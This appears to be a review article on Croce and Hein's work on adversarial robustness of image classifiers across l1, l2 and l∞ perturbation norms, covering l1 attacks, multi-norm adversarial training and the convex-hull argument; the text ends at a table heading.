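# Matthias Hein's group on adversarial robustness to several lp norms and on l1 attacks

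## Perturbation norms, adversarial training and the union of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-studied examples are pictures. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, label a cat as a truck. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes. To measure it, researchers first have to decide how large a change the attacker may make, and there is more than one sensible way to measure that size. A classifier that withstands changes that are small by one measure often fails against changes that are small by another.

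Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, at the University of Tübingen in Germany, worked on this problem in three papers published between 2019 and 2022. They looked for a way to train one classifier, with less computation, to resist several kinds of small change to its input. They also built better attacks for the l1 norm, the measure that researchers understood least.

### What each norm lets an attacker do

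Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of d = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The set of all valid images, [0,1]^d, is the image box. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, also a list of 3,072 numbers, and an lp norm measures its size. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute change.

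A threat model is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Here it is an lp-ball, the set of all δ whose lp norm is at most some radius ε, restricted to those that keep the altered image inside the image box. The table shows how large a change the usual CIFAR-10 radii allow. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so one step is 1/255 of the full range.

| Norm | Usual radius | Largest change to one value | Change per value if spread evenly over all 3,072 |
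|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 12 | the full range, 255 steps | 1 step |
| l2 | 0.5 | about 127 steps | 2.3 steps |
| l∞ | 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps |

With the l1 budget, an attacker can turn four black pixels white, changing twelve values by 1 each, and leave the rest of the picture alone. The l∞ attacker can change every value by up to eight steps. Changing them all by that much gives an l1 norm of about 96, eight times the l1 budget. None of the three balls contains another, so a model that resists every perturbation in one is not guaranteed to resist those in the other two.

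l1 attacks tend to make a few large changes, but the l1 ball does not require this. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change that l1 attacks could make to any single value and let them spread the rest of the budget over other values. They tried 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, and with caps of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median 97% of their original success. The CIFAR-10 budget in these runs was 4 rather than 12. The effect of the cap varied more across adversarially trained classifiers.

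### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard defence goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote robust training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, x an image, y its correct label, S the threat model and E the average over the data. The loss L is large when the classifier does badly on the image. The attacker solves the inner maximization to find the worst allowed perturbation of each image, and the trainer solves the outer minimization to find weights for which even the worst perturbation does little harm.

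Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a realistic network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, takes a step that raises the loss, moves the result back to the nearest point of the allowed set, and repeats. For l∞ one round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L) )

where α is the step size and Π is the return to the allowed set. The best direction for a step depends on the norm. Under l∞ every value moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under l2 the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. Under l1 the steepest step puts the whole move on the one value with the largest gradient, which is painfully slow in 3,072 dimensions. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore proposed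 SLIDE, an l1 attack that moves a chosen fraction of the values at each step. Croce and Hein's l1-APGD later improved on it.

Adversarial training runs PGD on the current network for each batch of images, then updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the clean ones. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient taken at the maximising point. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) acknowledge in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD finds that point only approximately. The case for the method is mostly empirical, since it has remained robust where many cleverer defences have failed. Ten attack steps per batch add ten forward and backward passes through the network, which makes training roughly ten times slower.

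Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack, relies on the same approximation. An attack can fail because it is weak, so every measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. There is decent evidence that the bound is close for l∞. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

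Early results for l1 were much worse. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on l1 PGD attacks, and it was reasonably robust to l1 PGD. But its robust accuracy at radius 12 fell to 7.9% once they added attacks that do not use gradients. In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning for each model, but the original ensemble only covered l2 and l∞.

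### Average accuracy and union accuracy

Results for several threat models can be combined as average accuracy or union accuracy. Average accuracy is the mean of the robust accuracies for the separate norms. Union accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in every threat model.

Suppose a model is tested on four images with three attacks, one per norm, and the l1 attack succeeds only on image A, the l2 attack only on image B, and the l∞ attack only on image C. Robust accuracy is then 75% for each norm and on average, but union accuracy is 25% because only image D withstands all three attacks. If all three attacks had succeeded only on image A, the robust accuracies would be the same, but union accuracy would be 75%. The overlap between failures cannot be determined from the separate accuracies, so Maini and colleagues compute the worst case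 for each image. Union accuracy can at most equal the lowest of the separate accuracies. *S2O* (2026), a paper on a training method that regularises a network's weights, still reports union accuracy for the same three norms.

The union is the better measure for security, as Tramèr and Boneh argue, because a real attacker can choose whichever kind of perturbation works on a given image. It doesn't cover an attacker who mixes kinds on one image, for example by using half the l1 budget and half the l∞ budget. Tramèr and Boneh also tested such mixtures, and their CIFAR-10 networks were about as robust to them as to the union.

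### Robustness to one norm does not carry over

The conference version of Croce and Hein's *Adversarial robustness against multiple l_p-threat models at the price of one* (2021) gives clear figures on this. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network of modest size, against one norm at a time and then attacked each resulting network in all three norms. The figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over three training runs, at the usual radii.

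| Trained against | No attack | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 38.0 | 6.3 |
| l2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| l1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 48.8 | 22.1 |

The l∞-trained network has 48.1% accuracy under l∞ attacks but only 6.3% under l1. The l1-trained network loses less, but the drop is still severe, from 59.5% under l1 to 22.1% under l∞. Averaging over the attacks hides most of this loss, since the l∞-trained network averages 38.0% but has a union accuracy of 6.3%. Under l2 attacks, by contrast, the network trained only on l1 comes within four points of the one trained on l2.

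A bigger network does not make an l∞ model robust to l1 attacks. Croce and Hein also tested the strongest l∞ model they had, a very large network that Gowal and colleagues had trained with extra data. Its accuracy was 65.6% under l∞ attacks and 8.1% under l1 attacks.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) more recently tested ten l∞-trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Relative to the l∞ score, accuracy fell by 12.3 points when averaged over norms and by 23.5 points under the worst norm, and the models were consistently weakest against l1. (The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, but the paper's results put that gap at 11.2.) The ordering agrees with Croce and Hein's, but the size of the drop is probably a large underestimate. Croce and Hein had already measured a fall of 57.5 points for the Gowal network, which is one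 of the ten. Talluri used only one l1 attack, the older EAD, at radii no larger than 10. The "worst case" here is also the lowest single-norm accuracy, and union accuracy can be no higher than that.

Better training cannot always remove the conflict. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a two-class problem with one strong feature, which a small l1 perturbation can flip, and many weak features, which a tiny l∞ perturbation can flip all together. They proved that no classifier for this problem can beat guessing on average against the two attacks. The data in the proof are far simpler than photographs, so it does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable for real images. In their experiments on real images, training against several perturbation types usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against each type alone.

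### Four ways to train against several norms

The natural response is to include all the norms in training. In the min-max problem, S becomes the union of the three balls, which is difficult to search without the computation of three attacks. Four schemes were available before Croce and Hein proposed theirs.

Tramèr and Boneh introduced two of the methods for training against several norms, MAX and AVG. MAX runs a separate PGD attack for each norm on every image and trains on whichever result has the highest loss, which directly targets robustness to the union. AVG runs the same attacks and trains on all the results, including those MAX would discard. With three norms, both methods take about three times as much computation as training against one.

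Maini and colleagues objected that each attack in MAX and AVG searches only its own ball. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs a single attack that tries an l1, an l2 and an l∞ step from the current point at each iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The three candidate steps share one gradient computation, and each needs its own forward pass to check the loss, so Croce and Hein estimate that MSD takes about twice as much computation as single-norm training.

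In the original experiments, MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10, against 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. On MNIST, however, MAX beat AVG, which Maini and colleagues took as a sign that the simple schemes are unreliable. MSD's lead over MAX disappeared when Croce and Hein retrained a ResNet-18 with each scheme, with MAX reaching 44.0% and MSD 43.9%.

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) draws one norm at random for each batch and runs only that attack, so it takes no more computation than single-norm training, however many norms are on the list. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) proposed it in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*. They estimated that multi-norm training took four times as much computation as single-norm adversarial training, which was already demanding (Croce and Hein's estimate is lower). They conjectured that a network needs to meet every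 kind of attack during training, but not all of them on every image. In Croce and Hein's retraining, SAT reached 40.4% robust accuracy in the union, which matched AVG with a third of the computation but was noticeably lower than MAX. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a study of a newer rule for updating network weights, also samples one norm per batch.

### The three Tübingen papers

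By 2021, the methods with better union accuracy took two or three times as much computation as adversarial training against a single norm, while those that took no more than single-norm training were a few points less accurate. Croce and Hein's method for avoiding this tradeoff drew on two of their earlier results.

The group began with a geometric result. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019, published at ICLR 2020) shows how much protection against the norms between l1 and l∞, including l2, follows from protection against those two. The group used this result to train networks with mathematical guarantees, though only for small networks and fairly small radii.

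*Mind the Box* (ICML 2021) addressed the weakness of earlier l1 attacks, which had handled the image box (the set of valid pixel values) badly. Its main contribution is l1-APGD, an attack strong enough both to test l1 robustness and to train for it.

The third paper combines the two. If l1 and l∞ together already cover l2, training can skip l2 attacks. Croce and Hein posted it on 26 May 2021 under the "price of one" title, where "one" refers to training against a single norm. The second half of that title was about how to "quickly fine-tune robust models to another threat model", and fine-tuning became more prominent when the paper appeared at ICML a year later as *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2022). They also renamed the training scheme from l1 + l∞ adversarial training to extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT).

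## Attacking and training within the l1-ball and the image box

An l1 attacker must stay within the intersection of the l1-ball and the image box. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) argued that earlier l1 versions of PGD handled this set wrongly, both when stepping to increase the loss and when returning to the set. Those attacks produced valid images but missed many that would have fooled the classifier, so classifiers tested with them looked more robust than they were.

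The box matters more for l1 than for the other norms because the l1 radius is large. At ε = 12, the l1-ball contains points where a single value has changed by 12, but the box limits the change in any pixel value to at most 1. The usual l2 and l∞ balls extend far less outside the box.

### The exact projection

When a step in Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE or the l1 attack of Maini and colleagues leads to a point u outside the allowed set, the attack projects u onto the l1-ball and then clips any value below 0 or above 1. The result is always in the allowed set, but it is often not the point in the set nearest to u.

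In an example with only two pixel values, the image is x = (0.9, 0.5), the radius is 0.6, and a step has carried the attack to u = (1.5, 1.0). The changes are 0.6 and 0.5, so their total exceeds the radius by 0.5. Projection onto the l1-ball reduces each change by 0.25 and gives (1.25, 0.75). Clipping to the image box then lowers 1.25 to 1.0. The attack ends up at (1.0, 0.75), an l1 change of only 0.35, because clipping removed the other 0.25. The exact projection takes into account that 0.9 can rise by only 0.1. That leaves 0.5 for the second value, enough to keep its whole change, so the result is (1.0, 1.0) and the attack uses the full 0.6.

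In general, the exact projection changes value i, in the direction of uᵢ, by

min( max(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, 0), γᵢ )

where γᵢ is the room between xᵢ and the edge of the box in that direction. If the changes fit the budget with λ = 0, as they do in the example, the work is done. Otherwise λ is the number that makes them add up to exactly ε. As λ grows, the total falls along a line with at most 2d bends, so the algorithm sorts the bends and walks down the list until the total reaches ε. Sorting dominates the cost, which is O(d log d), the same as for projecting onto the l1-ball alone. In practice the extra work is small. A 100-step run on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 27 seconds with Croce and Hein's attack and about 25 with SLIDE. (They acknowledge that Wang and colleagues had derived the form of the solution in 2019, though without an algorithm.)

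Croce and Hein proved that the exact projection never uses less of the budget than the shortcut, and uses strictly more under fairly weak conditions. In simulations, the difference was largest for sparse steps. When a step changed fewer than 50 values, the shortcut landed far inside the l1-ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. SLIDE changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10, so the shortcut should weaken it considerably. But giving the two older attacks the exact projection made them only slightly stronger on the two models Croce and Hein plotted, so the projection can't be the whole reason they were weak.

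### The steepest step

The other part of the problem is the direction of the step. PGD approximates the loss by a straight line and asks which allowed change δ raises it most. With w as the gradient of the loss, the problem is

maximise Σ wᵢδᵢ subject to Σ|δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1

Without the box condition, the whole budget ε would go to the value with the largest gradient. The box condition means that this value reaches 0 or 1 after a change of at most 1, so the rest of the budget has to go to other values. The solution is to rank the values by the size of their gradients, push each in turn to the edge of the box, and stop when the budget runs out.

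If the pixel values are uniformly random, the step changes about 2ε of them, because the room each value has to move is also uniform between 0 and 1 and averages one half. For ε = 12, the exact expectation is 24.7. Real pictures are not uniformly random, and the number depends on both the image and the gradient. With the same ε, the step changes exactly 24 values in a picture that is mid-grey all over, but only 12 if every value with a large gradient has room to move by 1.

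This partly supports SLIDE's choice of 31 values per step, which is not far from the theoretical average. But the best number varies with the image and the gradient, so no fixed number is always best.

### How l1-APGD works

An attack limited to 100 steps makes slow progress if each step changes 25 of 3,072 values. l1-APGD therefore starts by changing many more values per step and reduces the number as it goes. Each step moves the k values with the largest gradients by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. At the start, k is a fifth of all values, or about 614 on CIFAR-10, and the absolute changes in a step add up to ε.

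After every 4% of its steps, the attack updates its sparsity k and its step size. To get the new k, it counts the values changed by the best perturbation so far and divides by 1.5. If the new k is at least 95% of the old one, the perturbation has nearly stopped getting sparser, and the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it returns the step size to ε and restarts from the best point it has found. The rules don't fix the final sparsity, but the last steps changed roughly 2ε values on average, as the theory suggests.

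A stronger variant begins outside the allowed set. It spends 30% of its steps in an l1-ball of radius 3ε, then 30% at 2ε and 40% at ε, always within the image box, and projects the current point onto the smaller set each time the radius shrinks. The reasoning is that the most harmful perturbations probably lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, which are hard to find from inside it. In a larger ball these points are no longer on the surface, so the attack can reach them more easily.

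On the two models in Croce and Hein's comparison, the basic version was more effective with 25 steps than either older PGD attack with 100. They then ran the variant with 100 steps against 12 CIFAR-10 models, and it beat all the existing attacks on 11 of them. They also tried SLIDE with five sparsity levels, and the best level differed between models. Even with the best level for each model, SLIDE was less effective than l1-APGD on the same 11.

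### l1-AutoAttack and the published figures

Croce and Hein also built the missing l1 version of AutoAttack from four attacks. Two are l1-APGD with different loss functions, each run five times for 100 steps. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. The fourth is a new l1 version of Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's output scores. It tries square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. Clipping to the box worked badly here too, so l1 Square Attack triples the size of each candidate perturbation and then applies the exact projection, which makes the result sparser.

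The test on the 12 models used 1,000 test images and a radius of 12. Earlier papers had published l1 accuracies for five of the models. Three of these, the network of Madaan and colleagues and the AVG and MSD networks of Maini and colleagues, were trained on l1, l2 and l∞ attacks. The other two, from Kim and colleagues and from Xu and Yang, were trained for l∞ robustness.

| Model | No attack | Published l1 accuracy | Under l1-AutoAttack |
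|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 82.0 | 55.0 | 51.9 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 54.0 | 46.8 |
| MSD | 82.1 | 53.0 | 46.5 |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.9 | 81.18 | 15.1 |
| Xu and Yang | 83.8 | 59.63 | 7.6 |

The published figures were too high by three to seven points for the networks trained on l1 attacks, and by more than fifty points for the other two. The new figure for Xu and Yang's model is much more plausible than the published one, since two other l∞-trained networks in the test scored 8.3% and 4.9%. Kim and colleagues could not share their original model, so Croce and Hein retrained it from the published code, which makes that row less exact than the rest.

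A model by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng shows why the ensemble needs Square Attack. The model's gradients are nearly useless to an attacker, which makes it look robust when it isn't. With 100 iterations, the six gradient-based attacks left it with between 33.3% and 78.9% accuracy, and l1-APGD was not the strongest of them. Square Attack brought it down to 20.2%, and the full ensemble to 16.9%. SLIDE needed ten restarts to bring it down to 22.5%.

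To check l1-AutoAttack, Croce and Hein pooled five rival attacks (EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and the Pointwise Attack) and counted an image as broken if any of them succeeded. l1-AutoAttack did better than the pool on seven models and equally well on one, with less than half the computation. The pool did better on four, by at most 0.7 percentage points. One of the four was the network that Croce and Hein had trained with l1-APGD, whose robust accuracy was 59.7% under the pool and 60.3% under l1-AutoAttack. They suspect that the network had slightly overfitted to l1-APGD. That may be so, but the gap is six images in 1,000, and it was a little larger on Xu and Yang's model, which had never trained on l1-APGD.

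### Later rankings of l1 attacks

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, all limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their score, which has a maximum of 100, measures how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbations that any of the attacks found. Among l1 attacks on CIFAR-10, l1-APGD came second with 90.9, behind the newer PDPGD with 93.2. On ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs, l1-APGD came first with 98.0 against PDPGD's 97.3, but took about three times as long.

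This is a strong result, because l1-APGD works at a fixed radius and had to use part of its budget to search for the smallest radius at which it succeeded. The result also comes from competitors, since Rony was an author of ALMA. However, performance depends heavily on the implementation. The version of l1-APGD in ART, a widely available software library, scored only about 26 on CIFAR-10 because its five default random starts used up the budget before it could try smaller radii.

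In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues built ensembles from attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, so one run gives robust accuracy at every radius. They chose each ensemble's composition on 17 models and tested it on 13 others. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, their l1 ensemble matched or beat l1-AutoAttack on all 13 when scored on the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius. At the standard radius alone, it did so on 10 of the 13, and robust accuracy was 0.6 points lower on average than with l1-AutoAttack.

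The extra computation accounts for much of this. l1-AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, and it averaged at most 3,682 passes per image on any of the 13 models. When Scionis and colleagues limited their ensemble to 4,000 passes, l1-AutoAttack gave the lower accuracy at the standard radius on 11 of the 13. The new ensemble also relies heavily on the old attack, since three quarters of its 12,000 passes go to a version of l1-APGD that adjusts the radius as it runs and keeps the exact projection, the sparse steps and the sparsity checkpoints. It contains only gradient-based attacks, so it could overestimate the robustness of a model like that of Xiao and colleagues.

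### Why l1 training collapsed

Better attacks also changed the results of training. Maini and colleagues had seen l1 training fail, and Croce and Hein saw the same when they trained with ten-step SLIDE attacks. At first the network was robust to both SLIDE and a 100-step l1-APGD attack. Around training iteration 4,000, its accuracy under l1-APGD dropped to nearly 0%, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high.

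This is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes robust to the attack used in training but to little else. Wong, Rice and Kolter described it in 2020 for l∞ training with one-step attacks. In l1 training, it happened even with ten-step attacks, which usually prevent it.

Training on ten steps of l1-APGD avoided the collapse. Croce and Hein used the basic version, with first steps that changed 5% of the values instead of 20%. The resulting ResNet-18 had the 60.3% robust accuracy reported above, about eight points more than the next best model. Their later fine-tuning work raised the best figure to 70.2%.

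Croce and Hein had no firm explanation for the difference. They hypothesized that SLIDE, with its fixed sparsity, produces perturbations that all change a similar number of values, so the network is never trained on most of the threat model. l1-APGD varies the number from image to image. Tramèr and Boneh had also seen overfitting with fixed sparsity and had dealt with it by choosing the sparsity at random and taking 20 steps. But one of Croce and Hein's experiments fits the hypothesis less well. When they kept SLIDE's sparsity fixed but had each step change 5% of the values instead of 1%, training no longer collapsed, though robust accuracy ended up at only around 50%. So varied sparsity may help, but denser steps can be enough to avoid collapse without it.

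That points towards the explanation that Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They blame coordinate descent, the practice of moving only the few values with the largest gradients. It biases the attack towards sparse perturbations, and the network overfits to those and stays vulnerable to denser ones. Their remedy, Fast-EG-l1, takes a single step along the whole gradient, as an l2 attack would, and then projects the result onto an l1-ball:

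Δ ← Π( Δ + α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂ )

They set α to √ε and train at 2ε, twice the radius they want to defend. This gave 50.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.15% when training at ε. In their runs, ten-step l1-APGD training was more robust, at 55.77%, but took 2.58 hours compared with 0.67 for their method. l1-APGD also changes only selected values and did not collapse, so coordinate descent can't cause the failure on its own.

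Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences under l1, and the model from Jiang and colleagues came first by a wide margin. However, it was the only one of the 20 trained purely for l1, and the ranking did not include Croce and Hein's l1 network.

Another one-step method casts some doubt on whether sparse perturbations are the main cause of collapse. In *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022) proposed NCAT, which trains on the box-aware steepest step derived above. By the same calculation, that step changes only about 25 values at the full radius, on top of some random noise. Yet NCAT avoids collapse by raising the radius gradually from 0 to 12 during training and adding a nuclear-norm penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for a batch of clean images and for their attacked versions. Both were necessary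 in their experiments. With the growing radius but an ordinary loss, the collapse only came later, and with the penalty but a constant radius, the network still failed.

The penalty changes what the network learns as well as which attacks it is trained on, so NCAT doesn't settle the question of sparsity. For the l0 norm, which counts changes, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) found another cause, which is that one-step attacks place their changes in poor locations. Quite possibly, several weaknesses in the training attack can produce the same collapse.

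A ResNet-18 trained with NCAT for l1 alone reached 55.9% robust accuracy under l1 attacks, compared with 59.5% for one trained with ten-step l1-APGD. Its accuracy on clean images was also about five points lower. But it was much more robust to attacks in the other norms, and its union accuracy was 37.9%, against 22.1% for the l1-APGD network.

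## Why training on l1 and l∞ can also protect against l2

In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2022) trained networks only on l1 and l∞ attacks and expected them to resist l2 attacks as well. Their reason is geometric, and it starts from a much simpler kind of classifier. An affine classifier gives each class a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the boundary between any two classes is flat. The argument has three premises:

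1. An affine classifier that resists every perturbation in the l1-ball and every perturbation in the l∞-ball also resists everything in their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of points from the two balls.
2. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the hull contains an l2-ball of radius 0.614, which is more than the 0.5 required. The union of the two balls, without the averages, contains one of only 0.218.
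3. Trained networks behave enough like affine classifiers for this to be roughly true of them.

If all three hold, training can leave out l2 attacks.

### The convex hull and its l2 radius

The claim about affine classifiers holds because their decision boundaries are flat. If two perturbed images lie on the correct side of a flat boundary, so does every image on the straight line between them. Therefore, if no allowed l1 or l∞ perturbation changes the classification, adding one of each at half strength does not change it either.

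The hull is needed because the two balls leave many small l2 perturbations uncovered. The smallest perturbation in l2 norm that reaches the edge of both balls changes one pixel value by eight steps of 1/255 and every other value by about one step. Its l2 norm is only 0.218. But it lies deep inside the hull, since it is a weighted average of a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by eight steps and one that changes a single value. The smallest perturbation that reaches the edge of the hull changes about 383 values by roughly eight steps each and has an l2 norm of 0.614.

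The proof is short. Let m be the margin by which the correct class outscores a rival, and w the difference between the two classes' weights. The worst l1 perturbation spends its whole budget on the value with the largest weight and lowers the margin by ε1·‖w‖∞. The worst l∞ perturbation moves every value and lowers it by ε∞·‖w‖1. If the classifier resists both, neither amount exceeds m, and so

‖w‖2² ≤ ‖w‖1 · ‖w‖∞ ≤ m² / (ε1·ε∞)

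An l2 perturbation of size r lowers the margin by at most r·‖w‖2, so the classifier withstands every l2 perturbation of size up to √(ε1·ε∞). For CIFAR-10, this limit is √(12 × 8/255), or 0.614.

This bound is almost exact. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) proved that the largest lp-ball inside the hull has radius

ε1 / (ε1/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q)

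where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞, and q is the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. With the CIFAR-10 radii, ε1/ε∞ is 382.5 and α is 0.5. For l2, both p and q are 2, and the result is 12/√382.25, which is again 0.614. (The 2022 paper prints 0.6178 for the same formula and radii. This appears to be a slip and makes no difference to the argument.)

The union's l2 radius shrinks as images get larger, but the hull's doesn't depend on the number of pixel values. With 3,072 values, the hull's radius can be up to about 5.3 times the union's, depending on ε1/ε∞. At the usual ε1 and ε∞, it is 2.8 times as large.

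### Certificates for small networks

Croce and Hein used the theorem to prove robustness before they used it to save training time. Their proof method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that flat boundaries divide the space of images into regions, and within each region the network is exactly an affine classifier.

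For any correctly classified image, one can compute the l1 distance ρ1 and the l∞ distance ρ∞ to the nearest wall, where the walls are the edges of the region and the decision boundaries inside it. No wall crosses the l1-ball of radius ρ1 or the l∞-ball of radius ρ∞ around the image. Because the walls are flat, none crosses the convex hull of the two balls either. Putting ρ1 and ρ∞ into the theorem then gives a guaranteed radius for every norm between l1 and l∞.

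In ordinary networks the walls are usually too close for useful guarantees. MMR-Universal, the training method in the 2019 paper, pushes them away by adding a penalty to the loss. A wall at l1 distance d1 and l∞ distance d∞ from a training image contributes

λ1 · max(0, 1 − d1/γ1) + λ∞ · max(0, 1 − d∞/γ∞)

where γ1 and γ∞ are the distances to aim for and λ1 and λ∞ set the strength of the penalty. The penalty covers the nearest region edges and all the decision boundaries, and it has no l2 term.

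Croce and Hein then checked the trained networks with two existing verification methods. On CIFAR-10 they could certify 35.4% of test images against l1, l2 and l∞ perturbations at once. The network still classified 36.2% correctly under attack, so at most 0.8% of the images were robust but uncertified. For each of the ten other training methods they compared, they could certify no more than 2% of images. One of these was adversarial training on all three norms, whose network classified 42.9% of images correctly under attack but had none certified.

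The guarantees covered only small perturbations, with radii of 2 for l1, 0.1 for l2 and 2/255 for l∞. These radii are between a sixth and a quarter of the usual values. The network was also small, with two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 hidden units. It classified only 53.0% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 76.7% for the same network with ordinary training.

### How extreme norm adversarial training works

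E-AT gives up the guarantee and applies the geometry to networks of normal size. Croce and Hein recommend it only when the hull's l2 radius is larger than the l2 radius to be defended. Each batch then goes through four steps:

1. Choose l1 or l∞ at random, with the probabilities given below.
2. Attack every image in the batch in that norm, with ten steps of APGD on CIFAR-10.
3. Update the network's weights on the attacked images.
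4. Add the network's error rate on them to a running average for that norm, which starts afresh each epoch.

The probability of choosing norm p is

err_p / (err_1 + err_∞)

where err_1 and err_∞ are the two running averages. If the network currently gets 60% of the l∞-attacked images wrong and 40% of the l1-attacked ones, six batches in ten use l∞. The harder norm gets more of the training because it contributes most of the errors in the union. The error rates come from attacks that training runs anyway, so the weighting costs nothing.

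The weighting makes little difference when training from scratch. A ResNet-18 reached 42.4% union accuracy both with the weighting and when the norms were chosen with equal probability. The larger WideResNet-28-10 reached 46.4% with the weighting and 45.1% with equal probabilities. Croce and Hein designed the weighting mainly for short fine-tuning, where the network starts out much less robust in one norm.

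### Do trained networks behave like affine classifiers?

There is a gap in the argument even for affine classifiers. The proof assumes robustness on the whole of both balls, but training attacks stay inside the image box, and the tips of the l1-ball lie far outside it. Suppose one pixel value has weight 500 but can rise by only 0.2, while the other 3,071 values have weight 1 and plenty of room. Inside the box, the worst l1 attack of radius 12 lowers the margin by 111.8 and the worst l∞ attack by 112.0, so a margin of 115 survives both. An l2 attack of radius 0.5 lowers it by 125.4 and succeeds. The example is contrived, but it means that E-AT would come without a strict l2 guarantee even if networks were affine. (MMR-Universal avoids the problem because it measures distances over the whole balls.)

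Deep networks are not affine. Croce and Hein point out that ReLU networks are piecewise affine, but the pieces may be much smaller than the balls. The ResNet-18 in their from-scratch comparisons isn't piecewise affine, since it uses softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Tramèr and Boneh showed that the hull argument can fail completely when decision boundaries are curved. They described settings in which a non-linear classifier can resist the union of an l1-ball and an l∞-ball, but no classifier can resist mixtures of the two. Whether real networks behave better has to be tested experimentally.

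Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attacks test this quite directly, because the mixtures of two balls form their convex hull. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on l1 and l∞ with the MAX scheme, had 61.1% accuracy on the union and 58.0% under mixed attacks. An affine classifier would have lost no accuracy. The three-point loss is small, but it comes from a single attack that updates the l1 and l∞ parts in turn, and a stronger attack might lower accuracy further.

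MAX and MSD train on whichever option raises the loss most. When Croce and Hein made l2 attacks available to them, both methods used l∞ most often, l1 three to four times less often, and l2 almost never. This is good evidence that l2 attacks of radius 0.5 are redundant in training on CIFAR-10, but weaker evidence that the hull is the reason. A ResNet-18 trained on l1 alone already had 64.9% accuracy under l2 attacks, and E-AT raised this only to 66.4%. The l1-ball contains an l2-ball of radius just 0.22, so networks can be much more robust to l2 than the geometry guarantees.

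Another experiment distinguishes the effect of the hull from that of the union. Croce and Hein fine-tuned an l∞-trained ResNet-18 with several pairs of l1 and l∞ radii, from 6 and 16/255 to 24 and 4/255. The product of the two radii stayed the same, so the l2 radius of the hull did too, while that of the union more than tripled. The resulting networks had similar l2 accuracy at every attack size, though it should have varied a lot if only the union mattered.

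That favours the hull, but the test was fairly weak. All the networks were fine-tuned for only three epochs from the same l∞-trained model, which already had about 60% accuracy under l2 attacks. The test also never varied the hull's l2 radius, so it could not show whether l2 robustness changes with that radius.

### Results from random initialization

The table gives Croce and Hein's results for CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, averaged over three runs. Accuracies are in percent, and times are in seconds per epoch on one V100 GPU.

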